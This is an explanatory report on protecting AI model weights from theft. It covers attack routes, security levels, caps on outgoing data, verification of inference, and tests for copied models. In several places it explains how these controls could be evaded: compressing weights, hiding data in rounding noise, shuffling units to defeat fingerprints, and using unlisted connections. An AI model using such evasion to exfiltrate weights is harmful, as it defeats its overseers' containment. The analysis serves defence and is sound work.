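- running unauthorised code, for example through a software flaw that its maker does not know about (4 routes);
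- using stolen or guessed credentials (4);
- breaking the system that controls access (4);
- getting around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy (3);
- methods specific to AI, including distillation (5);
- eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks (3);
- getting physical access to the machines, up to an armed break-in (7);
- compromising suppliers (3);
- using people, for example by bribery, extortion or placing a candidate in a job (5).

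Most of the evidence comes from attacks on other kinds of organisation, and for a few routes the only evidence is experts' testimony about cases that are not public. RAND's list therefore shows which routes are possible, but not how often anyone has tried them on an AI company. It also includes distillation, which this report does not count as weight theft.

The less secure copy resembles an undeclared nuclear facility. A company can guard its main store very well and still have the weights stolen from a copy an engineer made for an experiment and forgot. It would not think to check that copy, for the same reason that inspectors before 1991 did not check the rest of Tuwaitha.

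RAND then defined five security levels according to the attackers that each should stop. Each level includes all the measures below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A log of access to sensitive data |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Monitoring of weight copies across the company's network |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Staff can use the weights only through restricted software |
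| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware protection for the logs |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

A company at RAND's security level 2 would already be recording much of what a certificate needs, but Ding was an insider, and RAND warns that insiders remain one of the biggest risks at that level. The hardware protection at level 4 would stop an intruder who deletes logs to hide the intrusion.

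RAND defines a system at any of the first four levels as one that can "likely" stop its attackers, but a system at level 5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to" stop them. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5. The experts disagreed about what it would take. Some thought the measures at level 3 would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. Public cases can't settle the disagreement because the attacks that would test it stay secret.

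In July 2026 RAND published a follow-up on know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It lists 44 routes by which someone could steal the techniques behind a model, and again defines five levels. Techniques are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and a thief may need only a few sentences. The report points out that a thief who has the weights can use that one model at once, while a thief who has the technique can apply it to many models if he has the chips and engineers.

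The follow-up fits the known breaches better than the 2024 report does, because the hacker at OpenAI and Ding at Google both took know-how. Certifying that nobody had stolen a technique would be even harder than certifying that nobody had stolen weights, since there is no single file to watch.

### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they alleged that since at least late 2024 DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had collected billions of tokens of answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train their own, probably with the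 Chinese government's knowledge.

The accusation concerns the models' outputs, not their weights. According to the agencies, the companies disguised their requests by sending them through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If a provider blocked one channel, software switched the requests to another. The agencies recommended that American companies look for unusual usage, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

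Three American developers had made similar accusations in February, and Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look odd for a busy customer, so Anthropic had to link the accounts to see the campaign. The White House had followed with its own accusation in April, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

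Some dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek gathered data for its V3 and R1 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they listed among its sources GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had first released R1 in January 2025. Perhaps the agencies also meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, and the dates are imprecise. This doesn't undermine the main charge, but it makes the list an unreliable record of which models' answers DeepSeek used to train each of its own.

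Victims of distillation have good evidence because every request passes through their own service, so they can review the accounts, payments and questions. A thief who copied the weights and ran them on his own machines would leave no such records after the copying.

### Why a rival's sudden progress proves little

A company that was far behind may be suspected of stealing weights if it releases a model almost as good as the leaders' best, but it can also catch up honestly because training methods improve quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, matching a two-year-old model takes about an eighth of the computing power that the original took.

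DeepSeek is a good example of how a company's results can have several explanations, none of which requires stolen weights. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests, although the company had apparently used about a tenth of the computing power and budget. Part of the difference arose because the published cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run. DeepSeek noted that this left out its earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimated that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. New methods accounted for some of the remaining difference, as did distillation if the agencies are right.

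The rule used earlier for states that shut out inspectors applies here too. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a rival has stolen a leader's weights at 5%. If a thief would make a sudden leap 60% of the time and a company that hadn't stolen the weights would do so 30% of the time, seeing a leap doubles the odds of theft and raises the probability to a little under 10%. If the observer then learns that the rival has distilled the leader's model, which makes a leap likely even without theft, say 55% of the time, the probability falls back to a little over 5%. The figures are invented, but the effect is general, because each additional way to make a leap without stealing weights makes the leap weaker evidence of theft.

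The absence of a leap is also weak evidence that nothing was stolen. An intelligence service could use a stolen model for hacking and never release anything. A company might train its next model on a stolen one's answers and release only that. A thief who wanted to sell access to the stolen model might need months to get the chips, and the public would see nothing until then.

A sudden jump in a rival's test scores is still a reason to investigate. If the rival releases its model's weights, as Chinese companies often do, analysts can compare the two models directly, which gives much stronger evidence than a test score. If the rival lets people see only the model's answers, analysts have less to examine, and the original owner's access logs may be the best evidence left.

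## Limits on outgoing data: can weights be accounted for like uranium?

A nuclear plant keeps accounts of its material, so a theft shows up as a difference between the amount on record and the amount on hand. An AI company can't detect the theft of model weights this way, because copying a file leaves the original in place. But the company can measure and cap the amount of data that leaves its buildings.

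### How a nuclear plant balances its books

Operators divide a plant into areas and measure everything that enters or leaves each one. About once a year they also measure everything inside. The difference between what the books predict and what the operators find is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35. The books say it should have 105 kilograms left, but the operators find 103:

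(100 + 40 − 35) − 103 = 2 kilograms

That gap does not prove a theft. In a store of sealed, numbered fuel assemblies, the gap should be zero, because inspectors can count the items. Operators of fuel plants that handle powders and liquids expect a gap, because some material clings to pipes and filters and every scale and chemical analysis is slightly off. In some years the gap is negative, meaning they measure more plutonium than their records show.

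The IAEA publishes the standard deviation of the measurement error it expects when a plant closes its accounts. It is 0.2% for enriching uranium, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for separating plutonium from spent fuel and 25% for a waste store. If the 0.5% applies to the 140 kilograms in the example's accounts, the standard deviation is 0.7 kilograms. Measurement error alone would then produce a shortfall of 2 kilograms or more only about once in 500 balances, so the operators would need to explain it. In a scrap store, where the expected error is 4%, the same shortfall would be unremarkable.

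Inspectors also have to judge whether a gap is big enough to matter. They compare it with the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. For uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched and 75 kilograms if it is low-enriched, because low-enriched uranium needs more processing. The missing 2 kilograms of plutonium are a quarter of a significant quantity.

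The two tests can conflict at a large plant. If a plant separates 800 kilograms of plutonium a year with a 1% error, the error is 8 kilograms, and an apparent shortfall of a significant quantity would occur by chance about one year in six. To catch a real loss of that size 95% of the time, with false alarms in only 5% of years without a loss, the error has to be less than about 8 / 3.3 = 2.4 kilograms. With a 1% error and one balance a year, that limits the plant to about 240 kilograms of plutonium a year. Larger plants therefore need more frequent balances, as well as the cameras and seals that back up the accounts.

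A thief could take a little at a time, which the agency calls protracted diversion. Inspectors can look for this by adding up the gaps over several years. If 2 kilograms went missing from the fuel plant every year, the total after four years would be 8 kilograms. Random errors partly cancel out, so the error in the total would only double, to 1.4 kilograms, far less than the gap. But if a scale always reads slightly too high or always slightly too low, its error grows in proportion to the number of years, and extra years help much less.

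The operators could also falsify the books, for instance by overstating a shipment or the amount thrown away as waste, so inspectors make their own measurements. If the operators know about a theft, the accounts list it as a removal, under the same code as an accidental loss.

### Copying leaves no gap

The equation cannot detect when weights are copied. A company that starts the year with one file, adds none and removes none will end with one file, so nothing is unaccounted for, even if ten people copied the file during the year.

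The company could instead keep a ledger of authorised copies. If it had 12 copies, made 3 and deleted 2, it should find 13, and a fourteenth on one of its own machines would be worth investigating. This is good practice and might turn up a copy that an engineer made for an experiment and forgot, but the company can't count a stolen copy on the thief's machine.

The copy still has to get there, though. If it goes over a network, it uses capacity in proportion to its size, so the company can look for the theft in its outgoing traffic.

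The file's size then plays a role like that of the significant quantity. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole, as a kilogram of plutonium is worth less than eight to someone building a bomb. If so, the company has to make sure that nobody can accumulate a whole file before someone notices, but it does not have to stop every leaked byte.

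### Capping the traffic

An outgoing-data limit is a cap on how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. Ryan Greenblatt proposed using one to protect weights in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Most files worth stealing, such as source code or a dissident's emails, are small, but the weights of a large model are enormous. Under a cap,

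shortest time to steal the file = size of the file / limit per day

A 2-terabyte file would take at least 20 days to leave through a connection limited to 100 gigabytes a day. That holds even if an intruder controls every computer behind the limit, provided he can't change the limit itself.

For that reason *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls named after the highest of RAND's five security levels, calls for companies to use hardware to cap the traffic leaving the "weight enclave", the isolated area where the weights are kept. The cap should hold even if every attempt at theft goes undetected. The standard also calls for companies to account for the bandwidth they use and watch the traffic for unusual patterns. It recommends moving systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary.

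Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, as part of the stricter security it adopted for its model Claude Opus 4. It presented them as a way to use the large size of the weights to make theft slower and easier to detect. The announcement did not say how low the limits were, so an outsider can't work out how many days they would delay a theft.

A model in training has no customers, so its developer can cut its internet connection altogether. On 23 October 2026, after a series of incidents, OpenAI said that it would no longer let its frontier models reach the internet during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). It described its containment measures in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. Its monitoring automatically stops a training job if a model reaches the internet, and OpenAI can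 halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

OpenAI was mainly worried about its own models, but the isolation also closes one route a thief could use. The 35 seconds are much more useful with a cap on outgoing data. At 1 terabyte a day, about 0.4 gigabytes can leave in that time, or 0.02% of a 2-terabyte file. Over an uncapped connection of 100 gigabits per second, more than a fifth of the file could leave. In both cases, the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order.

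### The customers' share

A company that sells access to a model can't limit outgoing data to less than the volume of answers it normally sends customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post about work by Roy Rinberg and four co-authors, estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day. At that rate, a 2-terabyte file could leave in two days.

The estimate is rough and seems to contain an arithmetic error. It starts from a trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and counts 2 bytes per token. That makes 2 terabytes, but the post gives 500 gigabytes. With this corrected, the same reasoning gives about 4 terabytes a day for OpenAI, and the file could leave in half a day. A commenter on the post estimated 1 to 10 terabytes per data centre per day, with model files in the same range. The 1 terabyte figure is best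 treated as a round number for working examples.

The post's remedy is to compress the customers' text before it crosses the limit and restore it outside. Because text is repetitive, a language model that predicts the next word well can store it in very little space. On real chatbot conversations, one such method reduced the text to 18% of its size, or to 9% with a model adapted to the topic. If all the traffic shrank to 9%, the company could lower the limit to about 90 gigabytes a day, and the two days would become 22.

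The paper behind the post, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), tests a far more extreme version. A small model outside the limit drafts an answer and sends ten yes-or-no questions to a large model inside it, so only ten bits have to leave instead of roughly 18,000. This closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Customers would still get many wrong answers that the large model could have got right, and the post says the method is not ready for use. If it became reliable, a company could apply the strictest limits to its most capable models.

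### Checking the answers themselves

Even under a low limit on outgoing data, an intruder who controls the servers that run the model could try to smuggle the weights out inside ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to drastically reduce how much data could be smuggled out like this, by recomputing a sample of the answers.

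The method relies on how a language model generates text. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using a random number generated from a starting value called the seed. A second computer with the same model, question and seed should therefore pick the same tokens.

In practice it picks almost the same ones. Computers round numbers, so a sum depends slightly on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware and the server's load. In the experiments, this rounding made more than one choice possible at only about 2% of positions.

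A gateway between the model's servers and the outside world logs each question, answer and seed. An isolated server then recomputes a random sample of the log with a trusted copy of the model. If an answer contains tokens that rounding can't explain, the security team investigates. Recomputing an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the isolated server already has the whole text and can process all its positions at once.

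The same idea gives an upper limit on what could leak. If the checker would accept only one token at some position, that position can't carry any hidden information. If it would accept two, the position can carry at most one bit. With two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions, the average is

0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token

whereas a free choice among 150,000 tokens would carry about 17 bits. The ratio is roughly 0.1%. This is a simplified calculation, which assumes that the outsider receiving the data does not know the seeds and that an intruder can't find questions with more open positions than usual. The headline result is more cautious, because it counts all the information that the accepted tokens could possibly carry, whatever method the intruder used.

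To measure that, Rinberg and colleagues gave 500 real user questions to four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and let each write up to 500 tokens per answer. For the largest model, less than 0.5% of the outgoing information could be hidden data. A service that sends 1 terabyte a day would then leak at most 5 gigabytes a day, and the time needed to leak a 2-terabyte model would rise 200-fold:

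2,000 GB / 1,000 GB per day = 2 days

2,000 GB / 5 GB per day = 400 days

The company does not have to check many answers. With answers averaging 2 kilobytes, 1 terabyte a day is 500 million answers. If an intruder tampers with 1% of them and the company recomputes one in 4,000, it will check 125,000 answers a day, including about 1,250 that were tampered with.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem. The paper gives the rate as under 1% in its abstract but as 0.01% in its list of results. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the method suggests, then at 0.01% about one honest 500-token answer in 20 would contain a flagged token, and at 1% nearly all of them would. A single flag therefore can't count as an alarm. The paper leaves it to the company's security team to decide how many flags, from which users or machines and over what period, should start an investigation.

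An intruder can hide data in the rounding differences between two uncompromised computers, much as a plutonium plant operator who steals less than the measurement error can hide the loss in the material unaccounted for. Accounting doesn't eliminate either hiding place, but it makes both small enough that a thief needs a long time to collect anything useful.

### Why the extra days matter

The IAEA decides how often to inspect nuclear material partly by how quickly a state could turn it into bomb parts. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The same reasoning applies to how often a company reviews its traffic logs. Monthly reviews would probably be too late to stop a two-day theft, but they would give the company 13 chances to notice one that took 400 days.

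Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance, *p*, of noticing the theft each day. The calculation is the same as for the steps on a route to a bomb, so over *T* days the detection probability is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

If *p*, the daily chance of detection, is 1%, the company has a 2% chance of catching a two-day theft and a 98% chance of catching one that takes 400 days. The 1% is invented, and assuming a fixed daily chance may overstate the company's odds, since an intruder who evades monitoring once may evade it every day. The months of undetected access in the SolarWinds case suggest this can happen.

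The delay also makes an undetected theft less useful to a commercial rival, but Nevo pointed out that this isn't true for someone who wants to do serious harm.

### What the company has to trust

The 0.5% figure depends on several assumptions, which Rinberg and colleagues list:

- the checking server is honest, and no intruder controls it;
- nobody can alter the logs without leaving a trace;
- the intruder can't predict or influence which answers the company will check;
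- every answer that leaves corresponds to a logged question;
- no information leaks through side effects such as timing or power use, and nobody carries off the hardware.

Most of these are ordinary security requirements, and the checking server is easier to protect than the servers it checks because it does not have to communicate with customers. But an outsider who wanted to rely on the result would also have to verify that the requirements are met. An IAEA inspector can weigh and seal a drum of powder, whereas someone checking an AI company would have to trust its logs or run the checking server themselves. That server needs its own copy of the weights, which would also have to be guarded.

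The paper's tests also covered only the standard way of generating text. The check would need adapting for speculative decoding, a faster method many companies use, in which a small model predicts the text ahead and the large one corrects it. The check would also miss weights leaked through the model's normal output, because the recomputed answer would match.

The method flags software faults as well as tampering, so a company might install it to keep its service reliable even if it considered theft unlikely.

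### What the count leaves out

Compression is the most damaging objection to the arithmetic. Brown and colleagues found that weights can shrink by a factor of 16 or more with little loss, if the thief spends some computing power restoring the model afterwards. Existing methods, designed for models that have to keep running efficiently, usually shrink weights by a factor of up to about four. In the table, the factor of 16 reduces the 2-terabyte file to 125 gigabytes.

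| Data a thief could use | Time for the full file | Time after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte a day, answers unchecked | 2 days | 3 hours |
| 5 gigabytes a day, answers checked | 400 days | 25 days |

If the company has a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day, it has only a 22% chance of catching the thief within 25 days. Compressing the weights 100-fold, the most Brown and colleagues consider possible, would cut the 400 days to four.

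The evidence for the factor of 16 comes from a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6% on a standard knowledge test after compression and retraining. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed less and retrained much less, scored 48.5% on the same test, where guessing would earn 25%. The 100-fold figure is based on how closely the restored numbers matched the originals in larger models, not on how well such a model then performed. So nobody has shown that a frontier model would still work well after this much compression. But a company choosing its limit should not assume that a thief needs a file as large as the one it stores.

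The limit also needs some slack, because demand varies during the day. If the company sets it at three times average traffic to cope with busy hours, an uncompressed 2-terabyte file could leave in 16 hours by using the whole limit. That would crowd out customers, and somebody would notice that the service had failed. A thief who wanted to avoid notice could use only the spare capacity, and a company that can predict its traffic well can leave less of it.

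Images, voice and especially video contain far more data than text. The SL5 standard assumes that a model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and says that companies need other controls where this is not the case. A company that streams video to millions of customers might well send out more data in an hour than its largest model contains.

A company that runs a model in several data centres has a legitimate need to send the whole file between them, and each transfer needs an exception to the limit. In nuclear accounting, if one plant reports shipping 100 kilograms and the next measures 95, the 5-kilogram difference is recorded for inspectors to investigate. Two data centres can similarly confirm that the right file arrived, but this check can't rule out that someone copied it on the way.

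Limits on outgoing data do little to protect small files. Companies and their customers often adapt a model with a small add-on file, 10 to 200 megabytes in size according to the text-compression post. At 1 gigabyte of outgoing traffic a day, a 100-megabyte file could leave in 2.4 hours. The documents that Linwei Ding took from Google were smaller still, so a limit low enough to delay the theft of a large model would hardly have slowed him.

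All these calculations apply only to the channels that the company measures. They do not cover weights taken out on a drive, which neither Brown nor Rinberg and their colleagues try to address, or weights sent over an unlisted connection, such as one to a backup site or a contractor. The list of outgoing connections therefore has the same weakness as a state's list of nuclear sites. An inspector could confirm that every listed connection has a working limit, but would still need some way to find any that the company had left off or did not know about.

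## Miqu and Pangu: recognising copied weights from the model itself

If a copy of a model's weights gets past the limits on outgoing data, the model's owner might still recognise it elsewhere. Similarly, uranium in the IAEA's wipe samples can sometimes reveal nuclear work at a site that a state never declared. With a stolen model, the evidence has to come from the weights, if whoever has them publishes them, or from the model's answers.

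### Miqu: a leak that the owner confirmed

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *mistral ceo confirms leak of new open source ai model* describes why people suspected it came from the French company Mistral. Its instructions for formatting questions matched Mistral's, and it was unusually good for a model that anyone could download. One researcher suggested that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantizing a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

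Some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model. Within days its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. He called the file a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2, Meta's openly released model.

Only the owner's confirmation settled where the model came from. The public clues were weak, since anyone could have copied Mistral's question format and chosen a suggestive name. The watermark, a hidden identifier that an owner plants in a model, could have been much better evidence, but Mensch's statement did not explain what it was or whether Mistral had used it to identify the customer.

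### Pangu: a correlation of 0.927

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had built its recently released model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, rather than training it from scratch as the company claimed.

A language model consists of a stack of layers, each containing several large tables of weights. Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the numbers were spread in four of each layer's tables. This gave them four curves per model, which they compared with the curves of other models. A correlation of 1 means two curves have exactly the same shape, and 0 means they have nothing in common. For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models scored between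 0.3 and 0.7.

HonestAGI also checked the method on models with a known parent. The most relevant was a Qwen model that its developers had converted from an ordinary design into a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights for each token. The curves stayed similar after the conversion, and HonestAGI suspected that Huawei had converted Qwen 2.5 14B in the same way.

Huawei's Noah Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025) reports that the lab admitted using open-source code, which it called common practice, and said it had followed the licences. Using the same code as another model is not evidence of copying its weights. HonestAGI's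 analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found a copy in an internet archive.

According to zhangxinyue (2025), commenters on Chinese forums objected that the spread of a model's parameters is not enough to show that two models are related. Later research gives them some support. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) applied the same measure to 27 pairs of models that came from different developers and had no shared parent. The scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.956, and five pairs scored higher than Pangu's 0.927.

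That comparison may be unfair to HonestAGI, because the two sets of scores may not be on the same scale. Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores in their charts to run from 0 to 1. If they also rescaled the listed scores, from the usual range of −1 to 1, the equivalent of Pangu's 0.927 would be about 0.96, just above all 27. Either way, some unrelated models come much closer to Pangu's score than HonestAGI's range of 0.3 to 0.7 suggests.

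The result does not clear Huawei either. In Chen and colleagues' tests, models that shared a parent scored 0.997 or more, but most of them had been retrained fairly lightly. Huawei said it had trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and a copy trained that much further might well score lower. A score of 0.927 is therefore compatible with both copying and independent training.

No neutral body appears to have settled the dispute. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) write in *modelDNA* that no neutral party could rerun the analysis, which is odd because HonestAGI had worked from official model files. Even if HonestAGI was right, Huawei did not steal the weights, since Alibaba had already released Qwen 2.5 14B for anyone to download. Huawei would instead have hidden where its model came from and possibly broken a licence.

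### Comparing two sets of weights

HonestAGI had to judge how high a correlation had to be to count as suspicious. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that calculates how often unrelated models would match by chance.

Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary. If someone shuffles the units and rearranges their connections to match, the model gives the same answers. Training starts from random numbers, so there is no reason to expect the fifth unit in one model to resemble the fifth unit in a separately trained model. Further training of an existing model changes its units but usually leaves them in the same positions.

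The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs are in the same order. For unrelated models, the pairing amounts to a random shuffle. If a layer had only ten units, a random shuffle would put them all in the same order about once in 3.6 million tries (10 factorial). The test combines the results from all the layers into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would line up at least this well.

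For Miqu and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent. For Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which Meta trained separately, it was 0.57. The Miqu result confirms Mensch's statement that Mistral had started from Llama 2. But anyone could have retrained Llama 2, so to show that the leaked file was Mistral's, someone would have to compare it with the file Mistral kept.

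The test also worked after substantial further training. It still identified Llemma as a descendant of Llama 2 after another 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself.

A thief could defeat the first version with almost no effort by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second. In most current models each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a thief has to shuffle both in the same way or the model stops working properly. The second version lines up the two models once using each set and checks whether the results agree. For a shuffled copy, both reveal the same shuffle. This version also works on models of different designs, and it still recognised a copy after the researchers replaced one of its layers and trained the replacement from scratch. The researchers have not proved that its p-values are exact, but the p-values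 behaved as they should on 141 unrelated pairs.

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool for speed. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and combines four measures, including HonestAGI's. It can miss copies that someone has rebuilt. For example, it found no match for SOLAR, whose developers had extended an existing model from 32 layers to 48.

### Testing a model through its answers

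A company running a stolen model would be unwise to publish the weights, but it might sell access to the model. The rightful owner could then ask the model questions.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for shared mistakes, as a teacher might when two pupils give the same strange wrong answers. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they select 40 that the owner's model gets wrong. The model must choose the same wrong option whatever order the options appear in, and prefer it by a clear margin, while an unrelated model must rarely choose it. They then ask the suspect model the same 40 questions. In one example, a retrained version of the owner's model gave the same answer as the original to 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated model did so on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

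Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use random prompts instead. They count how often the suspect model and the owner's model produce the same next token, and compare this with how often the suspect model agrees with several unrelated models. The test can falsely match models trained on similar data, and it can miss a real descendant that has been heavily retrained.

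The owner can also use the order in which the model saw its training data, which a thief is unlikely to know. Language models memorise later training passages slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage in a sample of the owner's training data, and check whether it rises with the passage's place in the order. The owner shuffled the data at random, so an unrelated model should show no such pattern, even if its developer trained it on the same passages.

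The pattern is faint, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. Detecting a correlation *r* takes roughly (*z* / *r*)² passages, where *z* is about 5.6 for a p-value of one in 100 million. If *r* is 0.01, the owner needs

(5.6 / 0.01)² ≈ 314,000 passages

which is a lot of questions to put to a rival's service without the rival noticing. An outside inspector would also need to know the training order, and companies are reluctant to reveal their training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a company could disclose the order of only a part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

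### How often the tests are wrong

| Test | What the tester needs | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, first version | Weights of both models | 210 pairs, 69 of them related | Found all 69 |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both models' weights | 13 related pairs, 107 unrelated | Found all 13, with no false matches |
| Zhang and colleagues | The owner's model and the suspect's answers | 98 related pairs, 672 unrelated | Found 87.8%, with 1% false matches |
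| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from unrelated ones | More than 600 models | Found 80–90%; 90–95% of its matches were right |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The training order and the suspect's answers, ideally with probabilities | More than 40 retrained models | p-value of one in 100 million or less for all but six |

The tests that use weights do better, but a perfect score in a small trial doesn't rule out false matches. If the true false-match rate were almost 3%, a tester would have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 107 unrelated pairs.

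False matches matter most when an owner tests many models without suspecting any one in particular. Suppose the owner puts Zhang and colleagues' questions to 1,000 models, five of which are copies. The test would flag about four of the copies and about ten models that are not copies, so most of the matches would be false. The test is much more useful for checking a model that the owner already has reason to suspect.

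The published rates also depend on how the researchers set up the trial. When Zhang and colleagues ran Nikolić and colleagues' test on their own models, it found only 19% of the related pairs at a 1% false-match rate. This was partly because they had prompted many of the suspect models in a chat format and the owner's model without one.

Further training changes a model's answers more than its weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which describes another answers-only test, gives the example of a model Nvidia made from Llama 3.3. After heavy retraining, its answers resembled those of Qwen models more than those of any Llama. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test was harder to evade. Three of the retrained models that came closest to evading it had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a thief who used that method would have damaged the model.

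None of the answers-only trials is good evidence of how well the tests would work against a thief who is trying to hide. Zhang and colleagues assume that the suspect's developer has not altered the model to evade the test, and they warn that someone who knew which public question set they draw on could do so. A thief could also filter the questions before they reach the model. Bin Adil and Aamir cite published attacks that defeated fingerprints researchers had thought robust.

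### Marks planted in advance

An owner who expects a theft can plant a mark in the model, as Mistral did. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a way to hide an owner's code in the pattern of a model's responses. The code includes spare bits, so the owner can still read it even if some of them change. Nearly all the bits survived retraining on three standard sets of instructions. In most settings, the code remained readable after the researchers deleted as much as 40% of the weights.

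Unlike the other tests, a mark can show whose copy leaked. If a company gives each customer a copy with a different code, the code in a leaked file points to the customer who had it. The company could also mark its internal copies, with a separate code for each data centre or research team.

But the company has to mark the copy before the thief takes it. Someone who steals an unfinished version from a training run, or an old copy an engineer forgot about, may get an unmarked file. An outside inspector would also have to trust the company's record of which code went where, and the company could change that record to blame a particular customer.

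### Stolen or distilled?

Distillation leaves no link between the original model's weights and the imitation's. Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled model as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no test of weights can detect distillation. This helps someone looking for theft, because a match between two sets of weights means that one developer started from the other's file or that both started from the same file.

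A match between answers is harder to interpret, because a distilled model is trained to copy another model's answers. Zhang and colleagues include distilled models among their related models, so a match on their test can't by itself establish that anyone took the weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test may have the same weakness, because they also detected the training order in text a model had written, and a new model trained on enough of that text might pick up some of the pattern.

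The six Chinese companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September 2026 could therefore fail a test that compares models' answers without having stolen any weights. An American developer could privately compare its own weights with any that those companies have published. A match would make the accusation much more serious, but without one the developer would have learned nothing about the companies' unpublished models.

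If a thief releases only a model distilled from the stolen one, its weights will not match the original's and its answers will look like the result of ordinary distillation. But if a rival's model shares the original's odd mistakes and the owner's logs show no sign of mass querying, theft becomes more likely, though the owner might have missed queries spread over thousands of accounts.

### A thief who keeps the model private

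All these tests need something from the suspect model, but the one by Kuditipudi and colleagues needs the least because it can work from text alone. The owner repeats the last part of the training run with the data in several new orders, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the models from the repeated runs. In their experiments, a few hundred tokens could be enough. However, with small models the test lost its power once the researchers trained the copy on extra data amounting to 1% of the original training. The owner also has to know which text to examine.

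A thief who keeps both the model and its output private gives the owner nothing to test. The chance of catching a thief this way is therefore

chance that the thief exposes the model × chance that the test then recognises it

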